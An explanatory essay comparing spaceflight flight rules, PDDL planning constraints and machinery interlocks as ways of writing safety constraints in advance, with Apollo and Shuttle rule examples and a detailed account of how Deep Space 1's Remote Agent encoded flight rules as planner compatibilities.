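# Flight rules, planning languages and interlocks: which safety constraints on autonomous systems can be written in advance

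## What do flight rules, planning languages and interlocks each constrain?

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold while a machine works, whatever task its operators have given it. Engineers have several established ways of writing such constraints before the machine runs. Spaceflight organisations agree on flight rules, which bind mission control and the crew. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, write constraints in a formal language, and a program then searches for a course of action that respects them. Factories and chemical plants fit interlocks, which block a dangerous action when a person or machine attempts it. Some systems have combined these approaches, such as Remote Agent, the software NASA used in 1999 to let a spacecraft plan its own activities. Developers of language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks from written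 instructions, now also have to decide which constraints to write in advance.

### The three kinds of constraint

A flight rule is a decision made before a mission about what to do, or not do, when a stated condition arises. (Aviation's visual and instrument flight rules are something different.) NASA called these "mission rules" during Apollo, and *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes them as agreements among managers, crews, flight controllers and the contractors who built the vehicles. Planners wrote many of the rules because they could not satisfy a constraint by changing the mission design and had to make sure nobody violated it in flight.

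The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reproduces a typical Space Shuttle flight rule from May 1988. It forbade daylight landings in a crosswind of more than 12 knots. The reason given beneath the rule was that the orbiter's handling became marginal at that speed in simulations. At night the limit fell to 10 knots, because the crew had more work and could see less beyond the runway's edges.

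Flight rules also cover matters without numerical limits. NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), written for the companies that fly astronauts to the International Space Station, includes rules on the division of authority between crew and ground, and on hazard controls such as powering down a unit before anyone connects its cables. It also covers launch commit criteria, the conditions that must hold for a countdown to continue to launch. For example, the Shuttle's proposed criteria ruled out a launch if the steady wind at the pad was above 22 knots. NASA says that fixing such criteria early is meant to "minimize the amount of real-time rationalization" when something goes wrong in a countdown. A launch team under time pressure can find reasons to accept almost any odd reading, and a limit that everyone accepted months earlier makes that harder.

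A planner is a program that searches for a set of actions that reaches a goal without breaking its constraints. It works from a domain model, which describes the states a system can be in, the actions available, and each action's effects and constraints. Since 1998 the common notation for such models has been PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wanted a domain to contain only its "physics", meaning what actions are possible and what they do. They left out "advice", meaning hints about which action to try for which purpose. A separate description, called the problem, gives the starting situation and the goal.

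An interlock is a device or program that blocks an action, or forces a shutdown, unless a measured condition holds. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2024) covers interlocks on guards, such as the door over a machine's moving parts. A cam, magnet or similar part on the guard acts on a switch, which signals to the control system whether the guard is closed. The dangerous function cannot start while the guard is open, and opening the guard while the machine is running triggers a stop command.

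That command brings the machine to a safe state, in which it can wait without doing harm. For a saw or a press, the safe state is standing still. NASA uses a related term, "backout", for ending an activity in a coordinated way and returning carefully to a known, safe state.

All three traditions also use the terms "specification" and "waiver". A specification states what a system must and must not do, and engineers check the design against it. A design that fully meets its specification can still cause an accident if the specification's writers missed a hazard. A waiver is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, not to apply a written constraint in a given case. In NASA's software handbook, "waiver" applies only to requirements already under formal change control, and a release from a requirement before that point is called a "deviation".

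NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) calls waiver requests "both an expected and accepted part" of setting proper requirements, but every requirement stays in force until the right authority formally grants relief. The person requesting a waiver must explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk would change, and what else the project will do to manage it. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it.

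### Goals, constraints and procedures

A goal is something to achieve, while a constraint is something that must hold in the meantime. For a taxi driver, reaching the airport is a goal and the speed limit is a constraint. A driver who speeds for ten minutes still reaches the airport, but has broken the limit, and driving carefully afterwards doesn't change that. Ghallab and colleagues define a solution as actions that are feasible from the starting state and end in a state where the goal is true. A goal of this sort puts no condition on the states in between, so anyone who cares about those states has to write constraints on them as well.

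Goals and constraints also differ in that a machine can satisfy many safety constraints by doing nothing, but usually can't reach a goal that way. These constraints are prohibitions, such as a speed limit, which a parked taxi never breaks. This is why designers so often choose "stopped" as the safe state.

A declarative rule states a condition without specifying how to bring it about, while a procedure is a list of steps. Mission control kept the two in separate documents, according to Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. A mission rule gave a condition or malfunction and then the ruling on it, with notes below. Procedures went into handbooks, as checklists wherever possible.

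Separating rules from procedures is useful because an engineer can check any plan against a declarative rule, including a plan nobody had thought of when the rule was written. A checklist protects only the people following it. But a rule alone leaves a controller to work out the steps under pressure, so operators need both, and the two have to agree. Keyser reports that Apollo teams developed rules and procedures in parallel and altered one when the other changed. Under NASA's 2015 standards, a procedure should also verify the relevant constraints before the task begins.

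### An illustration: the camera cover

Suppose a small spacecraft carries a camera behind a movable cover and turns by firing thrusters whose exhaust would dirty the lens. Its engineers therefore write the rule "the thrusters must not fire while the camera cover is open."

This is a declarative constraint. It includes neither the mission's goals (photograph a comet, then send the pictures home), which are specified elsewhere, nor the steps for complying with it. A procedure that complies might be to close the cover, confirm that it has closed, and then fire the thrusters.

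The sentence restricts two actions, although it explicitly forbids only one. Nobody may fire the thrusters while the cover is open, and nobody may open the cover during a firing. If exhaust lingers around the spacecraft for a few seconds after a firing, opening the cover then would dirty the lens without breaking the constraint as written. It is also unclear whether a cover stuck halfway counts as open. People who know the sentence's purpose will usually fill such gaps sensibly, but somebody has to fill them beforehand for a planner or a circuit.

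All three traditions could enforce this constraint. Flight controllers could adopt it as a rule and check the cover's reported position before sending any command to fire. A modeller could write it into a domain model, and a planner with the goals above would then put the actions in a workable order: open the cover, take the picture, close the cover, turn towards Earth. An electrical engineer could put a switch on the cover and wire it so that the thruster valves get no power unless the cover is shut.

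| | Flight rule | Constraint in a domain model | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what applies it | Flight controllers and crew | A search program | A circuit, a mechanism or a control program |
| When | People settle it before the flight and act on it when the condition arises | During planning, before the action | At the moment of action |
| What it can take into account | Telemetry, crew reports, records of past missions, engineers' judgement | The facts in the model and in the starting situation | The few quantities its sensors measure |
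| What happens when an action would break it | People follow the ruling or ask for a waiver | The search rejects that plan and looks for another | The device blocks the action or forces a shutdown |

The row on what each can take into account matters most for safety, because a constraint can't protect anything if it relies on wrong information. According to Keyser, the crew or the flight controllers began to use a mission rule when they recognised an abnormal condition. If nobody notices that the cover is open, even a good rule won't be applied.

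A planner has a different weakness because PDDL, by default, treats any fact missing from the description of the starting situation as false. Suppose a modeller forgets to list the fact "cover open" when the cover is open. The planner then treats the cover as shut and may schedule a firing at once. The resulting plan is correct only for the situation described in the file.

An interlock reads its switch at the moment of action, so an out-of-date description cannot make it fail in this way. But the switch registers only whether something is acting on it, and on a factory floor a strip of adhesive tape can do that. ISO uses the word "defeat" for foreseeable actions, by hand or with common objects such as coins and string, that bypass an interlock or make it inoperative. Like a waiver, defeat stops the constraint from applying, but it may happen without any of a waiver's safeguards, which are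 a record, a person with authority, and an estimate of the added risk.

### When the cover jams

Now suppose the cover's motor fails and the cover jams open. The spacecraft is slowly rotating, and unless the thrusters fire, its antenna will turn away from Earth. The controllers would then lose the link they need to send a fix.

The interlock works as designed and keeps power from the valves, so the lens stays clean but the spacecraft loses contact. If the planner's model includes the jam, no available action closes the cover, so the planner can't find a plan that obeys the constraint and keeps the antenna pointed at Earth. If the model omits the jam, the planner produces a plan that begins by closing the cover, and that first step fails.

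Flight controllers have more discretion. They can weigh a dirty lens, which might ruin some or all of the pictures, against a lost link, which might end the mission, and someone with authority can waive the rule. But this takes time and a working link, and a spacecraft far from Earth may have neither when the antenna begins to drift.

The usual advice to stop and wait does not help here, because keeping the thrusters off protects the lens but endangers the spacecraft. Real spacecraft have the same difficulty, because they must keep doing some things to stay safe. Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* describes telescopes that shut down everything non-essential when something goes wrong, but still turn their solar panels to the Sun and their antenna to Earth. When the Mars Odyssey orbiter spent about 21 hours in safe mode in July 2012, it was in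 an "Earth-pointed status", according to JPL's *Orbiter Enters, Then Exits, Standby Safe Mode* (2012).

Chemical plants can be similar. IEC 61511, a process industry standard, defines the safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", which doesn't require the process to stop. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* quotes that definition and adds that in some cases a safe state exists only while the process keeps running.

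One fix is to add an exception, so that the thrusters must not fire while the camera cover is open unless the cover has jammed and the antenna is about to lose contact with Earth. Shuttle engineers wrote exceptions like this. Their landing rules set minimum weather conditions but allowed an attempt in relatively poor weather if the only alternative was ditching the orbiter and the landing had a reasonable chance of success.

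Such an exception works only if somebody foresaw the case, and its new terms must be defined too. The interlock would need to distinguish a jammed cover from a slow one, and from a healthy cover with a broken switch. "A reasonable chance of success" is even harder to define, because no sensor measures it. Rules can also conflict in ways that no exception covers. The first rule in the shuttle section of NASA's *STS-120 Flight Rules* (2007), the rule book for a flight to the International Space Station, is titled "Conflicting rules".

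The Shuttle's proposed weather criteria include both constraints that a machine could apply and constraints that need human judgement. An engineer could build the 22-knot wind limit into a circuit with a wind gauge. The "good sense rule" requires the launch weather officer to report any other hazardous condition to the launch director, who may hold the countdown even if the weather violates no written limit. No gauge can detect "any other hazardous condition", so the rule specifies only who should report it and who should decide. Which safety constraints can people write in advance, exactly enough for a planner or a circuit to apply, and which have to wait for someone's judgement when the case arises?

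## How did mission control write its decisions down before a flight?

NASA had mission rules in Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space in the early 1960s, and continued to use them in Gemini, Apollo and the Space Shuttle program. In Mercury and Gemini, teams at remote tracking stations made some decisions largely on their own. By Apollo, fast data lines allowed one central team to control the whole flight, according to Kranz and Covington. That team sometimes had only seconds to act, so its members debated as much as possible before the flight.

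### The layout of a rule

The basic layout of condition, ruling and notes stayed the same from Mercury onwards. NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) added a column for the phase of flight, because the same failure can require opposite actions at different times. The table below paraphrases the rulings for a complete loss of telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft radios to the ground) from the lunar module, the craft that took two astronauts down to the Moon.

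| Phase | Ruling if all lunar module telemetry fails |
|---|---|
| Docked with the command module | Continue the mission |
| Powered descent, before the crew takes manual control | Abort, and dock as soon as practicable |
| Powered descent, after the crew takes manual control | Continue the mission |
| On the lunar surface | Lift off at the next opportunity |

The book defined its phases, so nobody had to work out during a landing which row applied. For example, the crew took manual control at "low gate", about 500 feet above the surface. General rules set out policy and specific rules dealt with particular failures. Where the two conflicted, the specific rule applied.

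NASA wrote some rules before settling their limits. It underlined provisional limits, and a few limits had no value yet. Under one rule in the book as it stood on 3 July 1969, two weeks before launch, a two-man moonwalk would end if an astronaut used the emergency oxygen system for more than "TBD" minutes.

Kranz and Covington add that NASA documented the reasoning behind each rule, including trade-offs that a reader might not guess from the ruling. Controllers could use this reasoning when a failure did not quite match any condition in the book.

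### Rehearsing and rewriting

Work on the rules began about two years before the first launch of a new programme. NASA headquarters set the general policy. The flight director, who led the team in mission control, worked with his staff to write guidelines for the particular mission. Individual controllers then wrote specific rules for the systems they monitored. The team also defined "go/no-go" points, at which it had to decide whether the spacecraft and crew were fit for the next phase.

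Testing started about 90 days before launch. Controllers and crew practised the mission together while simulation staff introduced faults in the spacecraft and the tracking network. Keyser reports that these sessions often revealed rules that nobody could carry out, because there was too little time or controllers lacked the necessary data. The team then changed those rules to allow for the delay or the missing data.

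After simulations, specialists in each area reviewed the rules, and the crew, the contractors and other parts of NASA took part in a wider review. The flight director ran these reviews, which also drew on new test results and failure analyses. The cycle of simulation, review and rewriting continued until lift-off. The 3 July revision of the Apollo 11 book replaced about sixty pages.

In some cases, Keyser says, the team could not write a rule that satisfied the existing constraints, so NASA had to change the mission profile (the planned path and sequence of manoeuvres) or the way the crew operated a spacecraft system. Changing the profile can remove the situation that would have required a rule, but it may use up fuel or time, or restrict the crew in some other way. The preparations for Apollo 11 included a dispute over such a change.

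### The telemetry dispute on Apollo 11

Mission planners had worked out which way the lunar module would point throughout its descent and ascent. They found that the ground would lose telemetry and tracking between 50,000 and 20,000 feet for landing sites more than 20 degrees of longitude from the centre of the Moon's near side.

The lunar module's contractors proposed several remedies. One was to turn the craft during that part of the flight so that its antenna pointed better towards Earth. The Apollo Spacecraft Program Office, which managed the vehicle's development, refused to change the hardware or software because of the weight, cost and delay.

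The crew agreed with that refusal, but they also opposed any constraint on where they had to point the craft, at least until simulations had shown that it was workable. They considered voice contact alone safe enough for that stretch. But the flight controllers had studied how losing data would affect crew safety and concluded that they needed all communications throughout, so they wanted the pointing constraint in the plan.

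The controllers' preliminary rules therefore required telemetry and tracking for the whole descent. Everyone involved then discussed what would happen if parts of the lunar module failed while the ground had no data, and the crew agreed to make the turn if necessary. After simulations gave them a realistic impression of the descent, both sides decided that the ground did not strictly need constant telemetry, but did need adequate data for each decision to continue.

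Engineers could calculate the gap in coverage from the geometry, but controllers and crew had to find out by practising how much data a team needs to make a sound decision.

The printed rule looks stricter than this outcome, because it required an abort if all telemetry failed before low gate. The two are compatible if a short, expected gap did not count as a loss, but the rule set no time limit after which a gap became a loss. Controllers who had taken part in the simulations probably knew what the rule meant, but a computer program would have needed the limit as a number.

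### Five minutes into the descent

Another Apollo rule covered whether the crew and controllers should give up a landing after a system failure. During the first five minutes of powered descent, they were to prefer an abort and could continue only if critical systems still had working backups. After that, they were to prefer landing and then launching from the surface, and could abort only if a failure threatened life support or the ability to land, take off again and reach a safe orbit.

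The reason was the amount of propellant left. The lunar module had a descent stage for landing and an ascent stage, with its own engine, for the return. Up to five minutes, the descent engine alone could still push the whole craft back into orbit. That would let the crew keep the descent stage's oxygen, water and batteries, which they might need if the rendezvous with the command module took a long time.

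After five minutes, the descent stage no longer had enough propellant to reach orbit. To abort, the crew would have had to rely on the ascent engine in mid-flight and leave the descent stage's supplies behind. If they landed, they could lift off about two hours later, after the command module had completed one more orbit. That would give them and the controllers time to analyse the fault and reconfigure the systems before following the normal ascent, which they had practised most.

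So stopping was safer early in the descent, but carrying on was safer later. The rule worked because the designers could calculate roughly when carrying on became safer, and because a clock reading could stand in for the propellant margin. A machine could easily apply the five-minute limit, but it would have more trouble with the later exceptions, which included "trends" that pointed to an impending loss of some vital ability.

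The controllers turned this guideline into specific rules for individual systems. The lunar module carried two independent sets of explosive devices, which among other things separated its stages. If one set failed in the first five minutes, the crew were to abort, and if it failed later, they were to continue. If both failed at any point in the descent, they were to abort.

The telemetry rule did not follow the guideline. A complete loss of telemetry after seven minutes still required an abort, even if the craft was working perfectly, presumably because the ground could no longer tell whether it was. Under the book's order of precedence, the specific rule applied rather than the guideline.

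### Problems without a rule

Keyser estimates that about 80 per cent of the problems that arose during Apollo flights, large and small, already had a documented response. In those cases the choice of action was "essentially automatic". Controllers solved the other 20 per cent during the flight, using the same logic they had used to write the rules.

When no rule covered a failure, mission control first considered how much time it had to respond. A catastrophic and urgent failure called for an immediate abort. Otherwise the team looked for the source of the problem, using the crew's observations, recorded telemetry and data from tests and earlier missions. If the source pointed to a coming catastrophe, they tried to avoid it by operating the systems differently. If not, they worked out which objectives the crew could still safely achieve. Keyser considers this less desirable than having a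 rule ready, because it leaves little or no time to review and simulate the new decision.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of problems that occurred for which someone had already written down a response. It does not measure how many possible failures the rules covered, whether the written responses were right, or whether controllers followed them. It also counts minor faults together with emergencies such as the oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13, so the other 20 per cent could include most of the danger or very little of it.

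Keyser doesn't say how many problems there were or what counted as one. Kranz and Covington give the same figure in nearly the same words, adding that the teams had also simulated these problems, so this is probably a single estimate. It also comes from people close to the work; Keyser, for example, was the contact for corrections to the Apollo 11 rules. Apollo's controllers spent years studying a small number of very similar vehicles, so the figure is a poor guide to how much written rules would cover in less familiar conditions.

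Apollo 12 is an example of what solving a problem in flight could involve. Lightning struck the spacecraft 36.5 seconds after lift-off on 14 November 1969. The strike disconnected all three fuel cells, which supplied the electricity, and left the main load on two of the three batteries meant for re-entry. As the voltage fell, the equipment that processed most of the electrical measurements shut off, as designed. Controllers lost telemetry at the same time and at first blamed the rocket's exhaust.

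The signal returned at 60 seconds, but with little information about the electrical system. John Aaron, the controller for that system, asked the crew to switch to the backup measuring equipment. They did so at 98 seconds, and the readings came back. Aaron then saw that the fuel cells were disconnected and asked the crew to reset them. Two were working again at 144 seconds and the third at 171. The rocket had flown normally throughout, and the spacecraft reached its planned orbit.

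The rules for Apollo 11, four months earlier, required an abort during launch if the spacecraft lost three fuel cells and one battery, but not for any failure of the command module's instruments or communications. If the rules for Apollo 12 were the same, losing one battery in addition to the three fuel cells would have required an abort.

Controllers could use such a rule to decide whether to abort, but not to identify the fault or the switch that would reveal it. The team depended on Aaron's knowledge of the spacecraft for that. Kranz and Covington credit the quick recovery to planning, training and the design of the controllers' displays. Preparing rules added to that knowledge, because controllers learned the systems as they argued over what to do when each one failed.

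### Weather rules for the Shuttle

For the Shuttle, NASA kept one generic book of flight rules for all flights and added an annex for each mission. According to NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006), work on an annex began eight months before launch, the main review came at three months, and the final version appeared at one month. The flight director and then the mission management team had to approve any rule change during the flight.

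NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006), written for shuttle flight STS-115, lists changes made to more than a hundred rules in the eleven weeks before its final edition. Where the annex conflicted with the generic rule books, it took precedence as a waiver for that flight only.

The Shuttle books also printed the reasoning directly beneath the rule. The 1988 landing rules reproduced by the National Academies show why this was useful. The crew had to see the runway along their steep approach path, but nobody on the ground could measure visibility along that path. The rule therefore set limits on the height of the cloud base and the horizontal visibility at the surface, which weather observers could measure.

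Surface visibility usually had to be at least 7 miles. At some sites, dust or smoke near the ground could reduce it without much affecting the view from above, so the rule allowed 5 miles there if the runway had a precision landing system and a weather aircraft confirmed that the landing aids were visible. Anyone who read the rule's explanation could see what the 7-mile limit was meant to ensure, and therefore when a lower limit was acceptable.

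The proposed launch criteria in the same collection date from the break in flights after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Many were simple numerical limits. The launch team could not start filling the external tank if the average temperature over the previous 24 hours had been below 41°F (5°C). Wind at the pad was limited to 22 knots steady, with gusts up to 32 knots. Rain in the flight path ruled out a launch because it could damage the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat.

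Lightning took up more space than any other hazard. A rocket can trigger a strike by flying through electrically charged cloud, so the criteria had to cover clouds that had not yet produced any lightning. Some of the main limits were:

- no launch within 30 minutes of lightning less than 10 nautical miles from the pad or flight path, unless the weather that caused it had moved farther away than that;
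- no flight within 10 nautical miles of a thunderstorm cloud, including the "anvil" that spreads from its top;
- no flight through a continuous layer of cloud at least 4,500 feet deep, if any part of it was between 0°C and −20°C;
- no launch if the electric field at the ground within 5 nautical miles had averaged more than 1 kilovolt per metre over any minute in the last 15, with an exception for false readings caused by smoke or fog under a clear sky.

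The flight rules defined the harder terms. For example, a thunderstorm cloud was any convective cloud that rose above the level where the air temperature is −20°C. Observers could therefore measure a cloud's height instead of judging whether it looked threatening.

The launch weather officer also had to have "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather did not violate these limits. If a radar failed, or cloud hid the sky and nobody could tell how deep it was, the officer could not assume that conditions were acceptable. A planner that uses PDDL's default would instead clear the launch unless someone had listed the dangerous cloud.

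The Good Sense Rule covered hazards that the other criteria did not. It could stop a launch but could not permit one that another criterion ruled out. The precaution had little downside, because a mistaken hold only keeps the vehicle waiting on the pad.

An orbiter cannot wait in space indefinitely, because its supplies run out. The 1988 landing rules therefore gave controllers a prioritized list of options if the forecast was bad for the planned landing. They could first try another runway or bring the orbiter down one orbit late. Next they could consider other times at the same site, including the next day, and then a secondary site. The last option was to "relax weather criteria", which the team would do during the flight if both sites were unacceptable.

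### The authority to go beyond the rules

Apollo's launch rules divided decisions between machines and people. During the first two minutes of the Apollo 11 launch, an automatic system would abort the flight if two engines failed or if the rocket turned faster than about 4 degrees per second in pitch or yaw, or 20 in roll. People had to judge most other failures. Controllers could light an "abort request" lamp in the cabin, normally after two independent signs of trouble, but only the crew or the automatic system could start the abort. For illness or contaminated cabin air, the rules set no threshold and left the decision to "team discretion".

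The book also allowed the flight director, after analysing the flight, to take "any necessary action" to complete the mission successfully. Because this permission was one of the rules, a flight director who departed from a specific ruling was still using authority that managers had approved in advance, unlike a waiver, which someone has to grant for the particular case. The mission director, who represented the Apollo programme's management, still had to be told of any recommendation to change the rules during the flight.

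The commander of the spacecraft had a similar power to take any action he considered essential for the crew's safety. If the crew lost contact with the ground, he also took over direction of the mission, but within the rules. Shuttle commanders later got their power from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which gave them "absolute authority" in every phase of flight to take whatever action they judged necessary for order and discipline on board, among other purposes.

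Like the Good Sense Rule, these clauses establish who may decide. Someone must still analyze the situation at the time to determine whether an action is "necessary."

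## How did Remote Agent turn operating rules into constraints for a planner?

The Apollo rules let a flight director take "any necessary action", but a flight director on Earth can rarely give a deep-space probe prompt help. Mission teams have therefore usually decided every command in advance. In the traditional method, which Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, engineers write a sequence of timed commands, often test it in simulation, and radio it to the spacecraft. If a serious fault occurs, the spacecraft may abandon the sequence and wait in safe mode for instructions.

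In this arrangement the flight rules stay on the ground, where engineers use them to check a sequence that is already written. Remote Agent used the rules to produce the sequence. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory built this software, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. NASA had launched the probe seven months earlier to test new technology. Operators gave Remote Agent goals, and it worked out the commands from a model of the spacecraft that contained the rules.

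### Who guarded what

Remote Agent consisted of three programs, as Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment*. The planner turned goals into a plan for the coming hours or days. The executive broke each activity in the plan into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software and checked the results. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, worked out the hardware's condition and suggested repairs.

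For the flight, the operators supplied only two goals: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. The planner could work out from its model that navigation required pictures of asteroids, that the camera had to point at each asteroid, and that the spacecraft therefore had to turn. The thrust goal was also a constraint, because it set a maximum to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid encounter that July.

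Each part of the system, including the people on the ground, applied different rules:

| Part | Examples of what it guarded |
|---|---|
| Planner | No pictures while the engine thrusts; no turns during a communication session with Earth; total power within what the solar panels supply |
| Executive | No change of attitude-control mode until the engine has confirmed its thrust; a device stays on for as long as a task needs it |
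| Livingstone | A request to abort the experiment if the power or data system enters a state that the model was not meant to cover |
| Conventional flight software | Basic steering; its own fault protection, which could shut Remote Agent down |
| Ground team | The choice of goals; the forecast of available power; a command to end the experiment |

The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the older fault protection. If Remote Agent didn't fix a fault quickly enough, the older software would shut it down and handle the fault. Everything Remote Agent sent or received passed through a small conventional program, so one command from the ground or from fault protection could cut it off.

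With that switch in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways for Remote Agent to endanger the spacecraft: using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or issuing a bad command. To guard against bad commands, engineers responsible for each subsystem read the commands from rehearsals. The team also ran an automatic flight-rule check on those commands, so the traditional use of flight rules remained as a check on their new use as planner constraints.

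To deal with wrong information, Livingstone tracked every command, predicted roughly what the sensors should show, and compared that with the actual readings. If the two disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain the readings. Its model listed the possible conditions of each component. A switch, for example, could be on, off, tripped, stuck or "unknown", which covered any behaviour nobody had foreseen.

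The sensors had such lists too, so Livingstone could diagnose a broken sensor on a working device. If a switch's position sensor reads "off" while current is still flowing through the switch, the sensor is more likely to be broken than the switch. Livingstone could make this distinction only where the spacecraft had a second reading to compare, which a simple interlock with one switch lacks.

### Timelines and compatibilities

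The planner's model represented the spacecraft as a set of timelines, one for each thing that could change, such as the engine's activity or the spacecraft's attitude (the direction it pointed). Each timeline had exactly one value at any moment. The attitude timeline might contain "pointing at Earth", then "turning from Earth to asteroid", then "pointing at asteroid". Each of these entries had a start time, an end time and sometimes other details, such as a direction. The planner could leave the times as ranges.

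Most earlier planners distinguished actions, which change the world, from states, which persist, but Remote Agent's planner treated both as intervals of time. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a spacecraft holding a fixed direction. This looks like a state, but the thrusters may fire more often to hold a precise direction than to make a turn, which may require firing only at the beginning and end. Treating both as intervals let engineers attach conditions to waiting or pointing as easily as to firing an engine.

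These conditions are the compatibilities. A compatibility belongs to a particular value, such as "engine thrusting", and specifies which other intervals must exist around any interval with that value. Let interval *I* run from time *s*(*I*) to *e*(*I*), and interval *J* from *s*(*J*) to *e*(*J*). The main relations are then simple inequalities:

| Relation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| *I* before[a, b] *J* | a ≤ *s*(*J*) − *e*(*I*) ≤ b |
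| *I* meets *J* | *s*(*J*) = *e*(*I*) |
| *I* met by *J* | *e*(*J*) = *s*(*I*) |
| *I* contained by *J* | *s*(*J*) ≤ *s*(*I*) and *e*(*I*) ≤ *e*(*J*) |

"before[10, 20]" means that *I* must end 10 to 20 time units before *J* starts, and "meets" is the same as "before[0, 0]". The bracket notation comes from *Next Generation Remote Agent Planner* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues), which describes a redesigned version of the planner.

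A compatibility can also list alternatives, and the planner must satisfy at least one of them. If the list is empty, the value cannot appear in a plan. Every alternative must specify what comes immediately before and after the interval on its own timeline, so that a finished plan has no gaps (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, 2000).

In this language an engineer writes a prohibition as a requirement. "Never take a picture while the engine is thrusting" becomes "every picture must fall within an interval when the engine is off". The two rules are equivalent only if the engine timeline has a value for every condition of the engine and "off" covers all the conditions in which taking a picture is harmless. If the engine can also be warming up, someone must decide whether a picture is acceptable then.

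### The camera cover as a compatibility

The earlier rule about the imaginary spacecraft, "the thrusters must not fire while the camera cover is open", looks like this in the redesigned planner's notation:

```
(thrusters == firing)
    containedBy (cover == closed)
    before[0,0] (thrusters == idle)
    after[0,0]  (thrusters == idle)
```

The first condition contains the safety rule. The other two only place the firing between idle periods.

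This version is more precise than the English sentence. If the cover timeline has the values "open", "closing", "closed", "opening" and "jammed", a cover stuck halfway does not count as closed, so the thrusters may not fire. The planner also cannot open the cover during a firing, because the "closed" interval must last until the firing ends. To allow for lingering exhaust, an engineer can add a time bound that keeps the cover closed for at least 10 seconds after the firing ends: *e*(closed) − *e*(firing) ≥ 10.

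Suppose a plan starts at second 0 with the cover open and the thrusters idle. The spacecraft must fire its thrusters for 15 seconds, starting within the first minute, and take a picture at second 80 with the cover open. The cover takes 20 to 30 seconds to close and 20 seconds to open.

1. It places the firing on the thruster timeline between two idle intervals. The firing may start at any time from second 0 to second 60.
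2. The firing needs a "closed" interval around it. The cover timeline has none, so the planner adds one.
3. "Closed" has its own compatibility, under which "closing" must come immediately before it. The planner adds that interval too. Closing takes at least 20 seconds, so the firing cannot start before second 20.
4. The picture needs an "open" interval, and "opening" must come before that. Opening has to begin by second 60. The cover must stay closed for 10 seconds after the firing, so the firing must end by second 50 and therefore start by second 35.

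The plan now includes closing and reopening the cover, although nobody asked for either action. The planner allows the firing to start at any time between seconds 20 and 35.

If the picture were due at second 60, the firing would have to start by second 15, before the cover could have closed. Since no start time would work, the planner would undo its latest choice and try another. If it ran out of choices, it could reject a goal.

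The real planner worked in the same way, on a larger scale. Jónsson and colleagues list four kinds of flaw that an incomplete plan can have:

- a detail without a definite value, such as the direction of a turn;
- an interval that has no place on a timeline yet;
- a set of alternatives from which the planner has not chosen;
- a compatibility whose required interval is missing.

The planner picked a flaw in the plan, chose a repair, and recalculated the possible values of everything the repair affected. It could satisfy an unmet requirement by using an interval already in the plan or adding a new one. In one example from the development work, a plan with 154 intervals took 649 search steps, about 64 per cent of which would have been necessary even if every choice had been right the first time.

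Jónsson and colleagues prove that this procedure can find a plan whenever one exists. The version that flew lost this guarantee because the team had to add rules about which repairs to try first and which to ignore, without which the search was too slow for the flight computer. These rules could make the planner miss a good plan, but every plan still had to satisfy the compatibilities. A mistake in the added rules was therefore more likely to leave the spacecraft without a plan than with a forbidden one.

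When a goal conflicts with a compatibility, the planner can give up the goal but cannot waive the compatibility. Any exception, such as one for a jammed cover, must already be in the model as one of the alternatives. On Deep Space 1, the decision to set a constraint aside stayed with operators on the ground, who could bypass the model by sending the executive a low-level sequence of commands that the planner did not check in detail.

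### Three rules from Deep Space 1

Bernard and colleagues print the compatibility for thrusting with the ion engine, which the model called SEP (solar electric propulsion). It has four conditions:

| In the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `contained_by (Constant_Pointing ?heading)` | The spacecraft holds the thrust direction the whole time |
| `met_by (SEP_Standby)` | The engine is in standby immediately beforehand |
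| `meets (SEP_Standby)` | The engine returns to standby immediately afterwards |
| `equal (DELTA MULTIPLE (Power) (+ 2416 Used))` | For exactly as long as it thrusts, the engine uses 2,416 watts |

The question mark shows that "heading" is a variable. Its value must match the heading of the thrust interval, so one compatibility covers every direction in which the spacecraft might thrust.

Power needs different treatment because several devices can use it at once. The planner added up the predicted peak consumption of all the activities at each moment *t* and required that

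*p*₁(*t*) + *p*₂(*t*) + … + *p*ₙ(*t*) ≤ *P*(*t*),

where *P*(*t*) is the power available from the solar panels. If *P* were 2,500 watts, for example, the planner could run the engine or a 140-watt instrument, but not both together. It might then schedule a period with the instrument off. The operations team supplied *P* as a forecast, so the constraint could protect the spacecraft only as well as the forecast allowed.

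The rule for turning contains even less of the relevant knowledge. A period of steady pointing had to follow a turn marked "LEGAL", but a module of the attitude-control software determined which turns were legal. The planner passed it the starting direction, the final direction and the start time, and the module returned the turn's duration and whether it was legal. The team therefore did not have to write the geometry a second time in a language ill suited to it, but an engineer who read only the planner's model would learn that some turns were illegal and not why.

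An encoding can easily leave out a condition, as happened with the camera. The camera constraints that Muscettola and colleagues published before the flight required the camera to be healthy and ready, with 140 units of power, and the spacecraft to point steadily in the right direction. They did not require the engine to be off, although the same paper explains that engine vibration would spoil a picture. *Next Generation Remote Agent Planner* includes the missing condition, `containedBy (engine == off)`.

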